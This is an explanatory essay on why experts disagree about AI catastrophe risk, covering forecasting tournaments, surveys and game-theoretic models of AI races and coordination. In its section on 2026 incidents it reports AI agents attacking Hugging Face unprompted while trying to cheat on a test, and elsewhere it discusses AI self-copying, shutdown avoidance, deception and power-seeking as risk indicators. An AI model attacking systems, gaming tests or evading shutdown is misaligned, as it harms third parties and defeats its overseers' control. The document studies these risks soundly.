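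The theorem therefore leaves people free to disagree if their priors differ. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson tried to limit that freedom by considering what people should believe about where their priors came from. Suppose genes make Ann an optimist and Ben a pessimist, and both know that they inherited those genes at random, regardless of how dangerous AI is. Ann must then admit that she could just as easily have been the pessimist, and that AI would have been no more dangerous if she had. Hanson concludes that she cannot keep her prior merely because it is hers. She may differ from Ben only if she thinks her prior came from a more reliable process than his. People who agree enough about the origins of their priors must therefore have the same priors.

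Neither result transfers easily to real disputes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and adds that people may find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge. Many people in the AI dispute also have reasons not to be honest. A company that faces regulation may gain by understating the risk, and a campaigner may gain by overstating it, so a listener cannot assume their estimates are sincere. Hanson's argument is also hard to apply because people can disagree about the origins of their priors, and hardly anyone can list the experiences that formed their outlook. His argument is still useful because it means that anyone, on either side, who says "I just have a different prior" has to explain why it deserves more trust than the other person's.

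### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, tested whether argument could bring such views closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on AI and other threats to humanity and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants worked alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others.

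The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent, and few people changed their minds. The two groups differed most on AI. AI experts gave a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction, and superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent.

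In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say the participants' failure to converge is puzzling if they were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody will soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast about 2100. In support, they report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The participants could also have failed to converge without this bias if they already knew the main arguments, because four months of discussion would then have given them little new evidence.

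The format may also have got in the way. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained that they had to argue in slow written threads, and one recalled usually waiting more than a week for a reply. A commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

Hanson's question about origins matters here too, because each side can claim that its own prior has the better origin. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A sceptic can say that people who already feared AI chose to become experts on its risks. The experts can reply that superforecasters developed their skills by forecasting elections and wars, which offer no example of a new kind of intelligence.

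Some estimates in this field may not reflect stable beliefs. When researchers asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds instead of percentages, the answers were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, because they have thought about such questions before, but nobody had tested this.

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. On this result alone, someone who had trusted both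 groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by nearly four to one.

A good record of forecasting the speed of AI progress does not yet show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than superforecasters did. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than those who did badly.

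### Sceptics and worriers in the same room

The institute then ran a much smaller and more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test or inquiry together instead of attacking each other's work separately. In April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by other effective altruists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

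The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports sceptical and concerned participants' estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation, by 2100. Over the collaboration, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. In odds, the groups differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and 210 at the end. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates.

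Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were fairly close on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

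These dates reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both generalisations are true, and both apply to AI, as a new technology and as a new intelligence, but the historical record does not show which one to reason from.

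The participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their views) that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5 per cent. A small effect is partly to be expected. As the institute points out, if one question were likely to settle the matter, people who could already estimate its answer would disagree less today.

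For most questions, evidence that would move one group would not move the other. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power harmfully. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers could be sensible, since they may notice things one has missed, but a group can also keep its view because everyone in it is waiting for the others to change theirs.

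Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 0.12 per cent chance of it would mean nearly ten million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, which is enough to justify substantial spending on prevention. It may not be enough to justify halting AI development, which also has large expected benefits. How far the disagreement blocks joint action therefore depends on how much the proposed action would require people to give up.

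### What experts believed by mid-2026

The institute now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the first results, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most experts are therefore not firmly attached to one number, so evidence could change their forecasts more than the public quarrels suggest.

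Experts and superforecasters now agree more closely on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares ratings that the same people gave nine months apart of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Experts' ratings rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half. The public's ratings hardly changed, and the gap between the public and the experts grew.

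Forecasts of danger depend heavily on how fast forecasters expect AI to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts from May and June. If AI were still only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. If by 2030 it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figure was 10 per cent. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 10 per cent chance should put the risk at 2.8 per cent, and someone who gave it an 80 per cent chance should put it at 8.4 per cent. Disagreement about speed can thus explain a threefold difference in estimated risk, but not the more than hundredfold difference between the sceptics and the concerned group in 2023.

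Some of the panel's forecasters gave low estimates because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. A government that cites such an estimate as a reason to do nothing has misread it, because the low figure depends partly on governments acting.

A different group of experts gave numbers that look far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. Assuming companies and governments added no further precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. The figure for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or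 weapons design, was 21.5 per cent, which the experts thought practical, affordable precautions would cut to 12 per cent.

Most of the difference from the other surveys probably comes from definitions. The Delphi study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to, say, democracy. The study also reports means, which a few high answers can raise. If nine people answer 1 per cent and one answers 90 per cent, the median is 1 per cent but the mean is nearly 10 per cent.

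| Source | Respondents | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, tournament | Superforecasters; AI experts | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38%; 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, collaboration | Sceptics; concerned group | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12%; 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |
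| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Experts; superforecasters | AI event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62%; 70% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Experts | Dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion or similar harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The table's fourth row is the most useful for a government. Superforecasters are less worried than experts about extinction, but they gave a slightly higher chance of a serious but limited disaster. Measures against disasters of that size could therefore draw support from people who continue to disagree about extinction. The public put the chance of such a disaster at only 35 per cent.

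In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent gave at least a one in ten chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. With other wordings of the question, the share was as high as 51 per cent. Someone who doubts that such AI will ever exist can still give a high answer, because the question assumes that it will. The survey is also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

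The Delphi experts agreed more about who should act than about which risks are most concerning. When they chose their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists. But for nearly all the risks, they assigned high responsibility both to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers.

### Did the incidents of 2026 bring views together?

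The institute's survey of AI risks closed on 10 June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can serve only as a baseline for measuring the attack's effect on people's estimates of the risks. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* within weeks of the attack, but they did not have to give a probability. Trump, who already opposed new limits, went on to call fear of AI a hoax. Neither reaction shows that anyone's estimate had changed.

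The sceptics of 2023 had said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them, and the incident came closer to that than any argument could. An attack that nobody ordered is easier to explain if AI systems readily pursue aims their operators don't share. But the agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test and OpenAI could stop them, so a sceptic can reasonably blame careless testing for much of what happened. The attack also doesn't clearly answer the question about METR's findings, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs, the opposite of avoiding shutdown.

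Suppose, generously, that everyone treated the incident as five times more likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe than if it will not. The median sceptic's 2023 estimate of that risk would rise from 0.12 to 0.6 per cent, and the median concerned participant's from 20 to 56 per cent. The gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to 55. A new survey that finds people further apart after the summer of 2026 would therefore not prove that either side ignored the evidence.

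### What can narrow the gap

People can decide what evidence would mean before it arrives. If Ann and Ben write down how likely a given test result is under each of their views, neither can explain it away afterwards, and the absence of a predicted danger counts as evidence just as its appearance does. It also helps to ask questions that will be settled soon, because forecasters then risk embarrassment if they are wrong, a risk that Karger and colleagues found missing from forecasts about 2100.

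Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability turned out to be weak cruxes in the 2023 collaboration, although people argue about them constantly. Capability measures also go out of date quickly. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR credited a model with 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Tests of whether models resist shutdown, or of whether safety training holds up in more capable systems, would be more informative about danger. Because the two camps respond to different findings, they need a set of indicators. They can also agree in advance on what to do if an indicator appears, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

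Adversarial collaboration is better at finding the source of a disagreement than at ending it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had collaborated with opponents said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. These are self-reports, and many of the scholars had refined their theories without abandoning them. The AI collaboration took 22 people roughly 1,200 hours in total and moved the sceptics' estimate by 0.02 percentage points. It also showed that the two sides mainly disagree about what happens after powerful AI arrives, so further research could be most useful there. Advisers to heads of government could spend 80 hours on such an exercise, though the leaders themselves will not.

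Shared evidence helps with the part of the dispute that comes from people knowing different things. The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to provide it. Britain commissioned the report after hosting the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, with an advisory panel that included nominees from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well precautions work, but it does not recommend policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

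Such a review can establish that an incident took place, how severe it was and which explanations the data rule out. It can also get people to use the same definitions, which would remove some of the contrast between the surveys above, but it cannot give them the same prior beliefs. The first edition acknowledged that experts disagree widely about loss of control, which some consider implausible and others likely. Researchers can sign the same account of the evidence as Bengio and still hold estimates far below his 20 per cent.

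## How beliefs about risk decide whether rivals race or hold back

Whether a rival races or holds back depends on what it would gain by racing, how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and what it expects the other to do. Two rivals may therefore agree to slow down even if their estimates of the danger are very different, or race even if their estimates are the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, is a way to work out how these factors combine.

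Arguments about an AI race often refer to two kinds of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. Promises are much more useful in an assurance game, because each side wants to keep its promise as long as the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still gain by breaking it.

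### The same race under different beliefs

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to race or pause. A catastrophe would cost each of them 200, whoever caused it. Its probability is p if both race and q if only one does. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each earns 50. A developer that races alone and avoids a catastrophe earns 100 and leaves its rival with nothing. A joint pause is safe but delays some profits, so each earns 40. One developer's expected payoffs are therefore:

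| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 40 | −200q |
| **Race** | (1−q)·100 − 200q | (1−p)·50 − 200p |

The payoffs change with the developer's beliefs about p and q:

| Beliefs | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried (p = 10%, q = 5%) | 40 | 85 | 25 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Worried (p = 50%, q = 40%) | 40 | −20 | −75 | −80 | Assurance game |
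| Alarmed (p = 60%, q = 40%) | 40 | −20 | −100 | −80 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

Two unworried developers both race and get 25 each, although they could have had 40 each if both had paused. Two worried developers will pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. Two alarmed developers pause without any agreement.

If its rival pauses, a developer gains from racing only if q is below 20 per cent. If its rival races, the choice depends on how much pausing alone would reduce the risk. By pausing, a worried developer would cut the risk from 50 to 40 per cent, which is worth 20 to it, but would give up a 50 per cent chance of gaining 50, which is worth 25, so it races. A developer that puts both p and q at 95 per cent would also race, because pausing alone would barely help. Fear of a catastrophe therefore does not stop a developer that thinks its rival will cause one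 anyway. Jacob Coxon attributed much the same reasoning to his former colleagues at Anthropic.

Suppose one developer is unworried and the other worried. The unworried developer races whatever the other does. The worried one expects this and races too, because it puts its payoff at −75 if it races and −80 if it holds back alone. Each estimates that a joint pause would leave it better off than racing, by 15 for the unworried developer and 115 for the worried one. Because they disagree about the risk, they won't hold back voluntarily, but both would sign an enforceable agreement.

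In this example, a developer wants an enforced pause once its own p exceeds 4 per cent, because racing together is then worth less than 40. Two developers can therefore sign the same agreement even if one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 90 per cent, but two that both put it at 3 per cent will not sign. An agreement requires both estimates to exceed 4 per cent, however far apart they are.

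The threshold depends on how much a pause is worth and how large a loss a catastrophe would bring. If a stricter pause were worth only 20 to each developer, both would need to put the risk above 12 per cent to want it. If a mild restriction left them 49, a risk of 0.4 per cent would be enough. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with an estimate of 0.12 per cent. Someone who took that as p would want the original pause only if the loss from a catastrophe were more than about 8,300, or some 166 times what each developer gains from a race that goes well. A person who counts the deaths of everyone alive may well accept such a figure, but a company that counts only its own losses will not.

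### How much trust a pause needs

In an assurance game, a developer also has to judge how likely its rival is to pause. The worried developer loses 5 if it pauses and its rival races, and gains 60 if both pause, so it should pause if it sees at least an 8 per cent chance that its rival will too. A less worried developer, with p at 30 per cent and q at 25 per cent, is still in an assurance game, but it loses 25 if it pauses alone and gains only 15 if both pause. It should pause only if it sees more than a 62.5 per cent chance that its rival will too.

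Two developers may both hold these milder beliefs while each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is unworried and will race regardless. Neither can then be more than 60 per cent sure that the other will pause, so both race, even though both want to pause and would do so if they knew each other's views. Public statements such as *Pacing the Frontier* can therefore change behaviour without containing any new evidence about AI.

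*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how trust affects a race between two firms. The firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium (a combination of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its own). When trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Both firms in the model know how dangerous the technology is, but a rival that thinks the danger is negligible would behave just like one that never stops, so conflicting priors can do the same damage as irrationality.

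### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that could build superintelligence. Their preprint, which has not yet been through peer review, answers critics who say that each state gains by racing whatever the other does. The model has five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leading state is ahead.
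- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing a safe race is as good as winning it, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the value of a safe victory, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how weakly the capability gap predicts the winner.
- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

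A state that races against a pausing rival improves its chance of winning. With σ at 0.1, for example, two equal states have even chances if they do the same thing, but one that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time. To find where a state changes its mind, let R be the rival's chance of winning when both do the same, and let B = (1−s)/σ. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/(1−s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1

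and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1−s) × (e^B − 1) × R − 1

For two equally capable states, these formulas give the following ranges of C:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race | Each does what it expects the other to do | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
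| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues call the three outcomes Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. When the states are equal, these correspond respectively to the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and the case in which pausing is always best. A fourth outcome, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states did the same. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because its lead is large enough to let it, and the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to win.

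The same figures apply when states misjudge the gap. If C is 2, both states pause when each believes it is this far ahead, and both race when each believes it is this far behind. American officials who tell the public that China is about to overtake the United States may therefore make racing more likely, even if they are right about the danger.

Several of the model's assumptions make a pause look better than it probably would be. In the model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing AI, but with maximum safety. Pausing removes all risk, causes no losses from delay, and leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged if both pause. Both states therefore always prefer a joint pause to a joint race, however small C is, so the model has no counterpart to the 4 per cent threshold. A government that wants AI's medical or military benefits soon would still have such a threshold.

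The 15 per cent risk is also less well founded than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the survey's figures of 38 to 51 per cent are shares of researchers, not probabilities, and the researchers were not asked how much risk a race adds. In the formulas, the same number, s, also determines both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains from it. If the speed gain stays the same but a state believes racing carries a 1 per cent risk, the state joins a pause only when C exceeds about 38, and pauses alone only when C exceeds about 171. The paper's optimistic conclusions therefore depend largely on governments accepting a figure that many of them would dispute.

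Roussel and colleagues treat C as objective and the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs to later work. Under their formulas, if two equal states estimate C at 1 and 5, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the less worried state races and the other follows, as in the worked example. If the more worried state instead estimated C at 10, it would pause alone.

They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. The trend seems real among researchers and the public. But the model depends on the beliefs of whoever decides, and the trend is harder to see in the White House, where Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

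### What rivals can see of each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model of an AI race, is more discouraging about the effects of information. In the model, several teams each have some skill at building AI and choose how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds AI first, and it causes a disaster with probability 1−s, where s is its safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

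Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Let n be the number of teams, e the enmity between them, s the level of safety they choose, from 0 to 1, and μ the range over which their skill varies on the same scale. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely.

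Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
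| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of teams' skill raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. Publishing detailed rankings of AI systems might have this effect. But at low skill ranges and low enmity, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. The model assumes that a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat, which rules out the fear that makes rivals hold back in an assurance game.

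Other kinds of information make a pause easier. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that can immediately see each other stop will always stop by a definite point. If each firm learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, they may never stop, because the first to do so would lose ground while the danger continued. At intermediate levels of trust, however, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, unless it is much faster. Rivals therefore benefit from seeing whether others have slowed down, but may be better off not knowing exactly who is ahead. The same inspections would probably reveal both.

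Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms speed up and slow down as often as they like. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop AI. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as it is in the model:

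- Below (1−g)(α−β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep pace with it give up much less growth. Funding safety research can therefore make cooperation easier as well as making AI safer.

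Repeated decisions also offer a partial way out of the prisoner's dilemma. For a wide range of profits, and as long as the hazard is not too high, two equally advanced firms can pace permanently if and only if both prefer pacing together to racing together. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race from then on. This threat replaces outside enforcement, but unless the hazard is so high that pacing survives any delay, it works only if firms quickly notice when a rival stops pacing. A developer that can hide a more capable internal model for months gains more by cheating. Firms in the model also agree on the hazard. If one believed it was below the lower boundary, the threat of a race would not deter it.

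People may not reason this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points. A winner who had made only unsafe choices had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and the chance was proportionally lower for a winner who had made fewer unsafe choices.

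Players did not choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than 60, and those who disliked risk were not more careful, although the experimenters had predicted both. The rival's last choice mattered more. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The experimenters had not planned the analyses that found these patterns, so the patterns need confirming. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

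### When the least cautious decides

Differing estimates of risk can cause harm even without rivalry. Suppose five developers all want what is best for the world, and each independently considers whether to publish the weights of a model that is too dangerous to release. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. With 20 developers it is 88 per cent. The most optimistic developer determines the outcome, because any one of them can publish without the others' agreement.

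The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They recommend that people in this position defer to some extent to the group's judgement. If the five developers published only when at least three of them thought it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

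These figures slightly overstate the danger, because developers read the same research and tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five developers would be no more dangerous than one, and a vote among them would not reduce the risk. The unilateralist's curse still matters more for AI than for most technologies, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights and a single mistake can't be undone.

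Vetoes create the opposite problem. If any one of 20 parties can block a useful safety measure, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 88 per cent. An agreement that needs everyone's consent therefore lets the party that most overestimates a measure's harm decide whether it goes ahead.

The unilateralist's curse and the prisoner's dilemma call for different remedies. Developers with shared aims can defer to a vote once they know about the curse, but a vote may not restrain developers in a prisoner's dilemma, who can gain by ignoring the majority even when they know what it thinks.

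### AI systems that bargain for their owners

Companies and governments may eventually have AI systems negotiate for them. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that even very intelligent systems could fail to reach a deal that everyone they represent would have preferred.

Negotiators usually have private information, such as whether they will carry out a threat. The standard solution in game theory assumes that everyone starts from the same prior about such facts and knows that the others do. The prior-selection problem is that separately built AI systems may not share a prior, because their priors could depend on accidents such as the random numbers used at the start of training or the opponents they met during it.

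Suppose a system threatens an attack in which its target would lose 100, and the target would lose 30 by giving in. The target gives in only if it thinks the threat has more than a 30 per cent chance of being real. If both systems use a probability of 20 per cent, the threatening system knows the target will refuse and has no reason to commit itself. If both use 50 per cent, the target gives in, which is bad for its principal but avoids the attack. But if the target uses 20 per cent while the threatening system assumes it uses 50, the threatening system commits itself, the target refuses, and the attack goes ahead, leaving both worse off because they misjudged each other's beliefs.

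More intelligence might not help AI systems agree on a prior, because many different priors are reasonable and the choice affects who gets the better deal. The systems would first have to bargain over which prior to use. A similar problem arises when several agreements would benefit both sides but each side prefers a different one. People also face this problem in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites experiments in which Western university students offered 42 to 48 per cent on average, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent, so a proposal that seems fair in one society could be refused in another.

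Torges thinks the developers are better placed to solve the problem than their systems will be. The developers don't yet know which arrangement would favour them, so they have less to quarrel about and can concentrate on avoiding disaster. They could agree on compatible training methods, or build one system together. This argument is strongest early on, and by 2026 the leading developers knew fairly well who was ahead and could each guess which rules would suit them. Still, they can probably agree more easily on how future systems should handle threats than on who must slow down today.

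### Is the difficulty exaggerated?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she points out that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all say that AI poses a huge risk. They are rich, clever and powerful, and one of them has been a world team champion at the negotiation game Diplomacy. She questions whether, if they decided together to pause, they would really fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out how to enforce the pause. One of those people is China's leader, but she sees no obvious reason why he would refuse to talk or ignore the danger to his own country.

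If these men are in an assurance game, Grace is largely right. They need to convince each other that they will pause, and well-connected people who meet often should be able to do that. Some of what they have said supports her. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

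Hassabis's answer, taken literally, describes an assurance game. Amodei's preference fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because players in both games want a joint pause. His worry about enforcement suggests that he expects somebody to cheat. It would be more revealing to ask each man whether he would still pause if the others already had and he could secretly carry on.

Grace's list also leaves out people who can spoil an agreement, such as Zuckerberg and the head of Nvidia, who joined Musk in stopping the plan for an industry self-regulator. Musk's role shows that even someone who warns of the danger may oppose a particular arrangement if he thinks it favours his competitors. Her argument is strongest against the claim that coordination is impossible in principle. The executives have not tried everything they could, and they cannot use the logic of a race as an excuse for not trying.

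### Is a race unavoidable?

The opposite view is that the structure of the situation forces everyone to race. In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Dasdan, a consultant, names five conditions that together produce such a trap. There are many independent actors, each can either do something that harms the others or refrain, doing it benefits an actor more whatever the others do, everyone would be better off if all refrained, and agreements are hard to enforce. Dasdan argues that AI meets all five and is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, partly because it has both civilian and military uses and cheating is hard to detect.

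The conclusion follows from the five conditions, which together describe a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no enforcement. The weak point is the claim that racing is the better choice whatever the others do. In the worked example, that stops being true once a developer believes that racing alone carries more than a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Whether a developer faces the dilemma therefore depends partly on its beliefs, which evidence and argument can change. The two-option choice is also a simplification, because developers can slow down a little and watch how their rivals respond.

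Dasdan's main recent example is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. The war shows how fast a race can go when each side gains by arming. But making drones does not risk accidentally destroying the country that makes them. Loss of control over AI would harm the country that caused it, which gives that country a reason for restraint that neither army has.

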